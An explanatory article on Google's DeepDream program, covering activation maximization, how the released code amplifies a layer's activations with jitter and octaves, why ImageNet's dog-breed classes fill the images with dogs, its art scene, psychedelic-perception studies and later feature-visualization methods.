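# DeepDream: how amplifying a network's activations produced dog-faced images, and what such images reveal

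## How DeepDream works, and the methods it grew from (2009 to July 2015)

DeepDream is a computer program that gradually changes a picture so that an image-recognition network responds to it more strongly. Three Google engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, described the technique in June 2015 and released the code two weeks later. When given a photograph of clouds, the program adds animal parts, towers or ornament to the sky, depending on the network and the settings. With the network Google supplied, many of the additions look like dogs, mostly because of the pictures in its training set. The images became famous as a curiosity, but the engineers had built the program to check what a network has learned. How well it does that depends on exactly what the program maximizes.

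### Networks, channels and gradients

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "tree frog". A convolutional network computes those scores in stages, or layers. Each layer has a set of small filters, which are grids of numbers (weights). The network slides each filter across the output of the previous layer and computes a number at every position, called an activation, which is large if the local pattern matches the filter and small or zero if it doesn't. A filter and its activations at all positions make up a channel, so a layer with 512 channels outputs 512 grids of numbers.

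In *Inceptionism*, the blog post that introduced DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) sketch what a network's layers respond to. The first might respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

Training sets the weights. For each labelled picture, an algorithm called backpropagation works from the output back through the layers and computes a gradient, which shows how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over a million or more pictures.

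Backpropagation can compute gradients for the input image as well as for the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives how much a chosen activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient ascent on the image keeps the weights fixed, adds a small multiple of this gradient to the image, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Most of the methods below are variations on this procedure that differ in the quantity they maximize, the image they start from, or how they constrain the result.

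### What came before

The idea has roots in the 1980s, when researchers were already inverting small neural networks, as Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out. It got its current name from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. First-layer filters are easy to look at, since their weights attach directly to pixels and one can print them as small pictures. Deeper units have no such picture. One could collect the dataset images that activate a deep unit most strongly, but then it is unclear how many to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image matters. Erhan and colleagues saw no reason to restrict the search to existing images. They looked for

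x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation with the weights held fixed, and ρ fixes the overall size of the input (otherwise turning up the contrast could raise the activation for free). They named this "activation maximization".

Their networks were small and were trained without labels on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly adjusted the image along the gradient to increase a unit's activation, rescaling the image after each step. Most of the nine random starts they tried led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the input and could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the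 unit they came from.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a convolutional classifier trained on the ImageNet challenge dataset, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Since this network had learned from labels, they knew which output unit belonged to which class, and could ask for an image of a class by name:

arg max S(I) − λ‖I‖²

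Here S(I) is the score of the class for image I, and the second term is a regularizer, a penalty that steers the search away from unnatural images (in this case, ones with extreme pixel values). They maximized the raw score rather than the probability that the network's final step, the softmax, computes from the scores of all classes. The probability of "goose" can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, even if the image looks no more like a goose. They also tried maximizing the probability, and the results were less visually prominent.

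The next precursor started from a particular photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a picture survives at a given layer. They recorded the layer's activations for the picture, threw the picture away, and started from random noise, changing it until its activations matched the record. In symbols, they minimized

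‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ₀ is the recorded set of activations, Φ(x) is the set for the current image, and R is a regularizer. One of the regularizers they used, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels.

Several layers retained photographically accurate information about the original image. Even the 1,000 class scores at the end of the network were enough to rebuild an image resembling it, although the same scores gave several visibly different reconstructions that were practically equivalent for the network. In their 2015 follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that reconstructions of a monkey or a spoonbill from a very deep layer contained multiple copies of the animal's parts at different positions and scales. Middle layers therefore hold a good deal of information about a particular picture, while deep layers hold fairly little about how its parts fit together,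 and both effects are visible in DeepDream images.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gave a reason for caution about using synthetic images to understand a network, despite the encouraging earlier results. They searched for images that an ImageNet classifier would label with high confidence, mostly using an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images and keeps the best scorers. When the algorithm changed individual pixels, it produced images that looked like static but reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When it built images out of regular patterns, the median confidence across all classes reached 88%, about the same as for natural photographs. People could not recognize the objects, but once told the class they could often spot a clue, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

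They then reran the method of Simonyan and colleagues, with minor changes, and let gradient ascent continue until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a regularizer made them more recognizable and lowered the confidence slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on the "baseball" side of the boundary is vastly larger than the part that real photographs of baseballs occupy, and nothing steers a search guided only by the score towards that part. So if a synthetic image looks like something, that is partly because some constraint kept the search near natural images. Of the fooling images they evolved against GoogLeNet (the classifier that DeepDream would use), 20.7% got the same top label from AlexNet, an older network with a different design. That is far above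 chance with 1,000 classes, so the images do carry some of what the classes have in common across networks, although most of them did not transfer.

### May to July 2015

Mordvintsev worked at Google in Zurich, on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results, and studied convolutional networks on the side. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on 18 May 2015, sat down to program, and by two in the morning had a report full of strange images, some of which he posted on an internal Google site. The date may be slightly off, because *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) reproduces an early image dated 16 May. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had been trying to get a network to add plausible fine detail to a real photograph, a task called super-resolution, and that "it added some details, but not the ones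 I expected."

Mordvintsev was not the first to keep a network's connections fixed and change the image instead, though Miller describes this as the great idea of that night. Erhan and colleagues had done it in 2009, and the Oxford papers on class images and inversion, which Miller names as Mordvintsev's lead, also used this method.

Earlier work on activation maximization picked a unit or a class in advance and usually began from noise or a blank image. Mordvintsev instead began from a photograph, and the program strengthened whatever a layer already detected in it. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" In their example, a cloud looks a little like a bird, and the program alters it to increase the network's bird-like activations. The network then responds more strongly to the altered cloud, and after enough rounds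 a detailed bird appears in the sky.

The same post shows the older kind of image, a banana generated from noise, and notes that this method works badly unless neighbouring pixels are constrained to be correlated, as they are in natural images. People have since used "deep dream" for both kinds, which causes some confusion. Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed "caricaturization" for the new kind, a good name because the procedure exaggerates what is already in the image.

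The post is dated 18 June. A second post, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), dated 1 July, announced the release of the code after programmers and artists had asked many questions about how the pictures were made. Users could choose the layer, the number of iterations and how far to zoom, or use a different network.

### What the code maximizes

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses Caffe, a software framework for neural networks. It loads a copy of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1, hence "Inceptionism") and by default targets the layer inception_4c/output, about halfway through the network.

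The heart of the program is a single line. Backpropagation normally starts from a gradient at the output of the network. DeepDream starts it at the chosen layer, and for the gradient there it simply copies in the layer's own activations. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, this amounts to maximizing

L = ½ (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

because the derivative of ½a² is a. The sum runs over every channel and every position in the layer. (The notebook's text gives the objective as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient points the same way, and since the program rescales every step to a standard size, the resulting image is the same.)

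Squaring the activations gives more weight to channels that are already strongly active. If two channels at one position have activations of 10 and 1, raising the first by 0.1 adds about 1 to L, while raising the second by 0.1 adds only about 0.1. Pixel changes that favour the first channel therefore get ten times the weight. If the objective were the plain sum of activations, the two channels would count equally.

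How the two channels change depends on whether they compete. If they respond to different features of the pixels, and equally readily, both grow in proportion, so 10 and 1 become, say, 11 and 1.1. If they need opposite changes to the same pixels, the stronger one grows and the weaker one shrinks. Suppose the second falls by one unit for every unit the first gains. By the time the activations reach 10.5 and 0.5, the ratio between them has risen from 10 to 21, and the next step favors the first even more. A channel at exactly zero gets no push, although changes that strengthen other channels may happen to activate it.

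Google's code differs from Mahendran and Vedaldi's version in this self-reinforcement. Their method also starts from the photograph and weights each activation by its size, but it computes the weights once, from the original photograph, and keeps them fixed. Google's program recomputes them at every step from the current image, so a faint hint of an animal in the clouds can come to shape how the image changes for the rest of the run.

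### One step, and forty of them

A single step of the program goes like this:

1. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave on one side come back on the other.
2. Run the network forward as far as the chosen layer.
3. Copy the layer's activations into the place of its gradient, and backpropagate to the pixels.
4. Scale the pixel gradient so that its average magnitude is 1.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
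5. Undo the shift, and clip any value that has left the permitted range.

The random shift is the trick known as jitter. A pattern that raises the activations only when it lines up exactly with the network's internal grid will get pushed one way on this step and another way on the next, whereas a pattern that works at any position accumulates. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter from Google's post, and found that it gave larger and crisper structures when they maximized the "tree frog" output of AlexNet. (Why exact alignment should matter so much belongs with the later work on noise.)

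The scaling in the fourth item keeps the steps from shrinking. Ordinary gradient ascent takes smaller steps where the slope is gentle, but DeepDream changes pixels by an average of 1.5 per step whether the layer responds strongly or hardly at all, so even a nearly blank sky fills with patterns. The program stops after ten steps, whether or not it has reached a maximum.

The program then repeats the ten steps at a larger size, working through four sizes in all, called octaves, each 1.4 times as wide as the one before. Using several sizes produces large shapes as well as small ones, because the network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels and can draw only small shapes on a big image. For the notebook's example, a photograph of the sky 1024 pixels wide and 575 high, the sizes are roughly as follows. The last column gives the final width of a pattern that was 50 pixels wide when the program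 drew it.

| Octave | Image size | Steps | Final width of a 50-pixel pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 10 | 137 |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 10 | 98 |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 1024 × 575 | 10 | 50 |

That makes 40 steps in all. Between octaves, the program subtracts the shrunken photograph from the result, which leaves only the detail the network has added. It then enlarges that detail and adds it to a fresh copy of the photograph at the next size. The photograph stays sharp because only the added detail is enlarged. The next octave's steps work on the combined image, so a large face from the first octave may acquire smaller eyes inside its eyes. This process gives DeepDream images their fractal look.

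Researchers kept using jitter and several scales after DeepDream. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the more systematic methods that followed, lists both as contributions of the 2015 work.

### Choosing a layer, and feeding the output back

The choice of layer determines which patterns appear. Targeting an earlier layer, inception_3b/5x5_reduce, fills the notebook's sky with edges and textures that look like brushwork. Higher layers produce complex features and sometimes whole objects.

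Mahendran and Vedaldi caricatured a photograph of a red fox at each layer of another network, VGG-M. The first block of layers did little except saturate the colours. The second convolutional layer brought out long, straight structures, the fourth round ones, and the fifth the fox's head. Later layers produced mixtures of fox heads, several of them in the background, where the photograph had no fox. This is decent evidence that the layers respond to different kinds of structure, but it comes from a handful of test pictures judged by eye. A caricature can also only exaggerate what a picture already activates, so a layer may respond to many things that the caricature doesn't show.

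The notebook also contains the loop that produced the endless zooming videos. It runs the full 40 steps, enlarges the result by about 5% around its centre, crops the edges, and feeds the image back in, repeating this a hundred times. By the thirtieth frame, only the middle 23% of the photograph's width is still in view. By the hundredth, about six pixels of that width are stretched across the whole picture and overlaid with the additions of some 4,000 steps. The choice of photograph then makes little difference, and random noise works just as well as a starting point.

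The rest comes from the network and the procedure. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* notes that some patterns appear more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning that many different starting images lead to the same few results.

A later version of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* adds a way to avoid the repetition. The user supplies a second picture as a guide, such as the photograph of flowers in the example, and the program records the guide's activations at the chosen layer. For each position in the image being altered, the program then finds the position in the guide whose activations match best, and uses those activations as the gradient in place of the image's own. This makes the sky develop features like those of the flowers, without any change to the network or its weights.

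## Why the images fill with dogs, and their use in art and perception research

The dogs trace back to a change in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest between image classifiers. ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million photographs, sorted under nouns from a database of English words, and the challenge uses only 1,000 of its roughly 22,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organizers' own account, describes how the list changed. They drew the 2010 version largely at random. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories because the contest now required programs to draw a box around each object, which is hard to do for a category like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make finer distinctions, and ran a side contest on dogs alone. GoogLeNet learned from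 the resulting list, which has 120 breeds (so about 30 must have been there already).

The organizers don't explain why they picked dogs. Hertzmann notes in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* that earlier tests of fine distinctions had used birds or clothing. In an essay on DeepDream's canines, Hawranke and Scherffig suggest that dogs were easy to label cleanly because kennel clubs had already standardized the breeds. They also suspect the organizers liked cute pictures.

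Counting classes could mislead if some classes had far more photographs than others, but here they don't. Russakovsky and colleagues give a total of 1,281,167 training photographs, with at most 1,300 in any class. A thousand full classes would hold 1,300,000, so the whole set is only 18,833 short. Even if every missing photograph were of a dog, dogs would make up 10.7% of the set, and the most they could make up is 12.2%. (Hawranke and Scherffig report that five of the ten largest classes are dogs, with the Yorkshire terrier first. Under that ceiling, though, the largest class is only about 1.5% bigger than the average one.)

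By the same arithmetic, most ImageNet pictures are not of animals. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study of ImageNet's wildlife pictures, counts 398 animal classes: 269 wild animals, 127 domestic breeds, and the trilobite and triceratops. They make up 40% of the classes and about 40% of the photographs. In the original blog post, Mordvintsev and colleagues were therefore wrong to say that the creatures in their clouds appeared because the network was trained "mostly on images of animals", unless the clouds came from some other network.

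### Why 12% goes so far

Dogs seem to take up much more than an eighth of a typical DeepDream image. Hertzmann observes that DeepDream images contain very few people, though people should be even more common than dogs if frequency alone decided what appears. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found human faces in 243,000 of the challenge photographs, about 17% of them. In each of 106 classes, more than half the pictures contain a face.

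The likely difference is in the labels. Only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of person (one is "scuba diver"), so during training a network gains little from telling one face from another. It gains a lot from telling dogs apart. Picking one class out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of information, where each bit halves the options. Knowing that the picture shows a dog supplies 3 of those bits, and the breed takes the other 7. A network that could recognize dogs perfectly but not breeds would still mislabel 119 out of 120 dog pictures. (Many of the human faces are probably also small or in the background, which would make them count for less.)

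Dog breeds are also hard to tell apart. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), by a team that entered the 2012 dog contest, points out that different kinds of husky can look nearly alike while dogs of a single breed vary a great deal. The digital-art organization Rhizome quotes a 2012 team as explaining that dogs' bodies bend into so many shapes that the head is the most reliable part to detect, so the team's program looked for eyes and noses. People designed that program by hand. A convolutional network facing the same problem needn't arrive at the same solution, but researchers later traced a circuit for dog heads inside GoogLeNet.

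There is some direct evidence that usefulness matters more than frequency. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each channel in a late layer, they showed online workers the image regions that activated it most and asked what the regions had in common. In the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 channels responded to dogs, and several more to legs, bodies and other dog parts. In the Places network, 15 responded to buildings.

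Zhou and colleagues then asked why some objects in the Places network had more channels detecting them than others. The number of channels correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. If ImageNet networks work the same way, 120 breed labels should produce more dog detectors than the same photographs under a single label, "dog". Training one network each way and running DeepDream on both would test this, but Zhou and colleagues didn't do that, so applying their scene results to dog breeds is still an inference.

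Household objects also fill many classes but rarely appear in the images. Hertzmann conjectures that this is because they share fewer features than animals do. Birds all have eyes and beaks, whereas a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. A channel for eyes could therefore help recognize hundreds of classes, while one for saxophone keys would help with very few. This seems plausible, but the rarity of household objects also depends partly on which layers people usually choose. Kogan (2015), in *Deepdream prototypes*, found chalice-like bowls by targeting a different layer.

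The last factor is DeepDream's objective, which favours channels that are already strong and so would make the images more skewed than the training set. But it can't be the source of the dogs, because it produces other things when the network is trained on other pictures.

### Networks without dogs

Anyone could try other networks in 2015, since the released code accepted them. When Mordvintsev and colleagues started from pure noise with a GoogLeNet trained on Places, they got buildings and landscapes. Hertzmann shows results from a network trained on places and another trained on cars, with what Hertzmann calls "mutant cars or buildings" instead of the familiar dogs. The blog The Neurocritic (2015) reproduces a picture that the artist Josh Nimoy made with a network trained to classify gender. Mario Klingemann, another artist, told Bailey that a network trained on album covers, with "skull"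 as one of its classes, tended to turn any face into a skull.

The original post mentions towers and pagodas growing along horizons. A given pagoda could have come from ImageNet's buildings or from the Places network, which *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* notes was used to make many of the post's images.

These comparisons are collections of striking examples, and the networks often differ in more than their training data. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a more controlled experiment, in which a network trained on one dataset is trained further on the other. The researchers matched each of 256 late channels to the labelled objects, textures or colours it responded to before and after the switch. When an AlexNet trained on Places was trained further on ImageNet, several channels became dog detectors, including one that had responded to hair. When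 the order was ImageNet and then Places, a channel for white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog channels came to detect horses and cows.

Slightly more than half the channels kept their old meaning in each direction, and the ones that changed often still responded to a similar shape, texture or colour (a white dog and a waterfall are both white and streaky). So the training data can create or remove dog detectors without any change to the network's design. The experiment measured channels rather than DeepDream images, and used AlexNet rather than GoogLeNet, but together with the picture comparisons it is strong evidence that the dogs come from ImageNet. It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from the number of dog photographs, the breed labels, the shared parts or the objective.

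### The dumbbells with arms

The 2015 post gives another example of the training photographs affecting the generated images. Mordvintsev and colleagues used the older method, starting from noise and maximizing a class, to make pictures of dumbbells. The dumbbells appeared with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network had perhaps never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

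The arms have a different cause from the dogs. No class in the list is "arm", but if arms appear in most dumbbell pictures, then an arm is good evidence for the label, and nothing in the training penalizes a network for using it. Mordvintsev and colleagues offered this explanation as a guess and didn't report how many of the photographs included arms. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) describes a similar case. Its method groups images that produce similar activations, and one group consisted of people holding fish. When the researchers checked the training pictures for tench, a freshwater fish that anglers like to pose with, almost all of them showed someone holding the fish.

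Such a picture is a useful reason to check the data, which is how Mordvintsev and colleagues intended it to be used. It doesn't show that the network fails to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor, because an arm can raise the "dumbbell" score without being necessary for it. Testing that requires running the network on photographs of dumbbells on floors.

### Puppyslugs and artists

Klingemann remembered that a DeepDream image of a strange creature leaked onto Reddit before anyone there knew how to make one. When Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code on 1 July 2015, they asked people to tag their pictures #deepdream. According to Know Your Meme's *Google DeepDream*, there were over 10,000 tagged pictures by 6 July. The software was hard to install, so programmers quickly set up websites that would process anyone's photographs. Three weeks after the release, Mike Tyka listed seven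 of these sites in *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), which also collected the artists' early experiments.

Most people used the same network, and many of the pictures looked alike. People called the typical creature, part dog and part slug, a "puppyslug". Bailey, who collects digital art, thought the style had become kitsch within a month or so because Google had given the code away. Mordvintsev disagreed and told Bailey that the same network can produce "a beautiful universe of patterns" if people choose more carefully what to amplify.

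The artists who got furthest from puppyslugs changed the network or how they ran it. Klingemann trained a network on album covers and also switched off selected activations, a technique he called "neural lobotomy", which produced unusual textures. Gene Kogan made animations by zooming into the output while moving back and forth between layers. Tyka thought that training new networks on new pictures was the real way to get more out of DeepDream.

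Gray Area, an arts foundation in San Francisco, worked with Google on the first exhibition and auction of this art. The event showed work by ten artists and engineers and raised almost $98,000. According to memo.tv's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), the most expensive piece, at $8,000, was Memo Akten's DeepDream version of a satellite view of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

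The labels in the exhibition distinguished DeepDream from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another. Both methods change an image while keeping a classifier's weights fixed. Style transfer is much easier to direct because the user supplies the look, whereas plain DeepDream takes it from what the network learned. Later image generators differ more from DeepDream, since they are trained to produce pictures, while DeepDream uses a network trained to label them. Hawranke and Scherffig say that DeepDream "may have started" current generative AI, and describe its ability to generate images as a side effect of trying to understand networks. Its influence on people is easier to document. Mordvintsev told Bailey that many people had gone into machine learning after seeing the images, and that some had chosen their doctoral research because of them.

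Hertzmann wonders whether any of this would have happened if the challenge organizers had chosen cars instead of dogs for their fine distinctions, because the car and building pictures are less compelling. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (Hertzmann, 2019) proposes more generally that images hold viewers' attention when they combine realistic visual cues in unusual ways. A puppyslug, for example, has convincing fur and eyes on an impossible body. The support for both ideas is mostly examples, but researchers could test them by showing people DeepDream images from different networks.

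In September 2025, Mordvintsev received a Swiss AI Award in Zurich and gave a talk on ten years of DeepDream (Kate Vass Galerie, *Alexander Mordvintsev wins the Swiss AI Award 2025*, 2025). By then, psychologists had also used the program in their laboratories.

### The comparison with psychedelic visions

People compared the images to LSD visions from the start. If the likeness is real, it would be useful to researchers, because psychedelic drugs are legally restricted and affect the whole body as well as vision. A video that reproduced only the visual effects would help researchers separate them from the drugs' other effects.

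Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, built the Hallucination Machine. They filmed the University of Sussex campus with a panoramic camera, ran DeepDream on every frame, and carried part of each frame's pattern into the next so that the creatures wouldn't flicker. Participants watched through a virtual reality headset and could look around.

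Twelve people watched both the altered and the original video, in varying order, and rated their experience on a questionnaire from an earlier study in which 15 people had received psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. The altered video scored higher on seven questions, including those about patterns, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space, after a standard correction for testing many questions at once. This is good evidence that the altered video feels odd, but weaker evidence that it feels like taking a drug, because the control was an ordinary video. Another heavy distortion might also have scored highly on patterns and strangeness.

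Suzuki and colleagues compared the video with psilocybin using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference between two groups than no difference. By their convention, a value above 3 supports a difference and one below ⅓ supports its absence. Of the 14 questions they could compare, only overall intensity, apparently weaker for the video, had a value above 3, and none had a value below ⅓. The other 13 values, from 0.36 to 2.99, are inconclusive, though the value for "strange" was just below 3. Suzuki and colleagues describe the experiences as broadly similar, but this rests mostly on a failure to detect differences between two small groups of different people in different studies.

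Their second experiment gave a clearer result. A new group of 22 people watched both kinds of video and, on hearing a tone, held down a mouse button for what felt like one, two or four seconds. People on psychedelics often report that time stretches or shrinks. The altered video made people feel less as if they were "really there", but it did not distort their sense of time, and here the Bayes factor (0.19) supports the absence of a difference. So strange visual input is probably not enough to distort time, at least over three minutes, and the drugs' effect on time may depend on something else they do to the body or brain.

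In *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021) tested whether brain activity becomes less predictable when people watch DeepDream video, as other researchers had found under psychedelics. They recorded EEG, the electrical signal at the scalp, from 20 people who watched a two-minute film clip on an ordinary monitor and then, ten seconds later, a DeepDream version of it. One way to measure unpredictability is to note the order of high and low values in each short stretch of the signal and compute the entropy of those orders, which is highest when every order is equally common.

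During the DeepDream clip, this entropy was higher over the front of the head (p = 0.036), and there were more connections between recording sites in the gamma band, at 25 to 45 cycles per second (p = 0.016). These effects were moderate in size, and Lempel–Ziv complexity, another common measure of unpredictability, showed no significant difference in either of the two versions tested.

The order of the clips is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the original first, because a pilot had suggested that the DeepDream clip was intense and its effects might linger. That was a reasonable precaution, but changes in alertness or boredom over the session could account for some of the result. The study also had no drug group. Greco and colleagues compare their findings with published work on psilocybin and ayahuasca and conclude that the video elicited similar brain patterns, though they also call for a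 direct comparison. The result fits the psychedelic interpretation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the brain responds differently to a busy, unfamiliar video.

Later work has moved towards applications before settling this question. *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* reports that people took longer and more winding mouse paths to their answers after DeepDream exposure, which the researchers link to the entropy result, but participants' performance did not improve. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* proposes DeepDream in virtual reality as a promising aid in treating alcohol use disorder.

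Suzuki and colleagues also propose a reason for the likeness. One theory of perception holds that the brain constantly predicts its input, and that hallucinations occur when the predictions outweigh the signals from the eyes. They argue that DeepDream similarly imposes what a network has learned onto a picture, with early layers producing geometric patterns and later ones producing objects, much like simple and complex hallucinations in people. They call this a functional parallel, not a computational one. But they also describe the program as reducing categorization errors, while Google's original code has no correct category, so it has no error to reduce and only amplifies activations. This makes the parallel with prediction looser than their description suggests.

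The content of the visions is an even weaker point of comparison. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a review of such simulations, stresses that the patterns emerge from a network's training and are not designed by hand, but people did choose the training categories. The dogs on the Sussex campus reflect the 2012 class list, and a network trained on Places would have produced buildings there instead.

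## From DeepDream to systematic feature visualization (2015 to 2020)

DeepDream amplifies everything a layer detects in a photograph, so its images reveal little about any single channel. The obvious next step was to start from random noise and maximize one channel at a time, but without further constraints, the activation climbs while the image fills with high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article in which Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert set out a systematic method, calls this noise the enemy. After enough steps, some of what the channel normally detects also appears, but the noise still dominates, and carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove it.

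### Where the noise comes from

Part of the cause is the way convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the problem to layers that move their filters by more than one pixel at a time, as many do. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two positions of the filter, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all positions, so pixel 3 gets about twice the gradient of pixel 2 if the weights are similar. In two dimensions the factors multiply, and some pixels get about four times the gradient of others. Gradient ascent adds this uneven gradient to the image, which produces a checkerboard pattern.

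Networks also shrink images by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window. During backpropagation, the window's whole gradient goes to the position of that activation. Odena and colleagues believe this causes a second, less regular kind of noise.

The checkerboard pattern explains why jitter helped DeepDream so much. If the image stays still, the same pixels get extra gradient at every step. Shifting the image by one pixel moves the extra gradient to their neighbours, and over many steps much of the pattern cancels out. Odena and colleagues got severe artifacts when they ran DeepDream without the shifts and milder ones with them. They suggest that DeepDream also benefits from optimizing many features at several scales, because the artifacts partly cancel. Less of this cancellation happens when an image is optimized for a single channel.

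The gradient is accurate here, because a pixel under two filter positions does affect the activations more than its neighbour. Noise concentrated on such pixels therefore excites the channel. This noise is related to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases the network responds strongly to patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs. Odena and colleagues suggest that uneven gradients may make adversarial examples worse, but they didn't test this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

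### Three families of regularizers

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, but the basic version left isolated spikes in their images because it gives one jump of 10 brightness levels the same penalty as ten jumps of 1. They switched to squaring the differences, which raises the penalty for the single jump to 100 and keeps the ten small ones at 10 in total, so changes spread out. This removed the spikes but also some sharpness. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect and also loses sharpness, because the edges of real objects are high-frequency patterns too. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves strong edges, does slightly better.

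Another family of methods generalizes jitter by shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Small amounts are enough to suppress much of the noise, but other faults remain. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, list unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. The fragments appear because the gradient combines two changes that each raise the "ostrich" score, strengthening an ostrich already in the image and starting another elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by letting pixels near the centre change for more steps than those at the edge. This favours a single central object, whether or not a high score requires one.

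The strongest regularizers are learned from real photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image. They then searched over codes instead of pixels, maximizing

h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where y is the code, G(y) is the image the generator makes from it, and h is the activation of the unit under study. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The images look far more natural than earlier ones, but it is harder to tell whether a detail comes from the unit or from the generator.

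Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, made up of the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. For one network they cut the copied pictures into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, false colours and blur for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones. So the generator doesn't simply make every image look like a normal photograph. The alterations were drastic, though, and each network had to detect them to get the labels right, so the generator might still hide subtler features that a network responds to.

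They also investigated why pictures for dog classes often showed blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs. For five classes, including the Irish terrier, they moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into a separate class and retrained the network. The image generated for the new terrier class showed a dog standing on its feet. Only 4% of the original Irish terrier photographs had that view, so the blobs reflected the training pictures more than a fault in the method. However, the method's image quality tended to fall as the network under study became less like the one the generator had learned to invert. A worse picture for GoogLeNet than for AlexNet therefore needn't mean that GoogLeNet had learned worse features.

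Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put many of these methods into one formula. Each step changes the image x by

ε₁ ∇ log p(x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(c | x) + noise

Here p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A search without a regularizer has ε₁ = 0 and no noise. Simonyan and colleagues penalized extreme pixel values, which amounts to assuming that p(x) is a bell curve, and a bell curve describes photographs very poorly.

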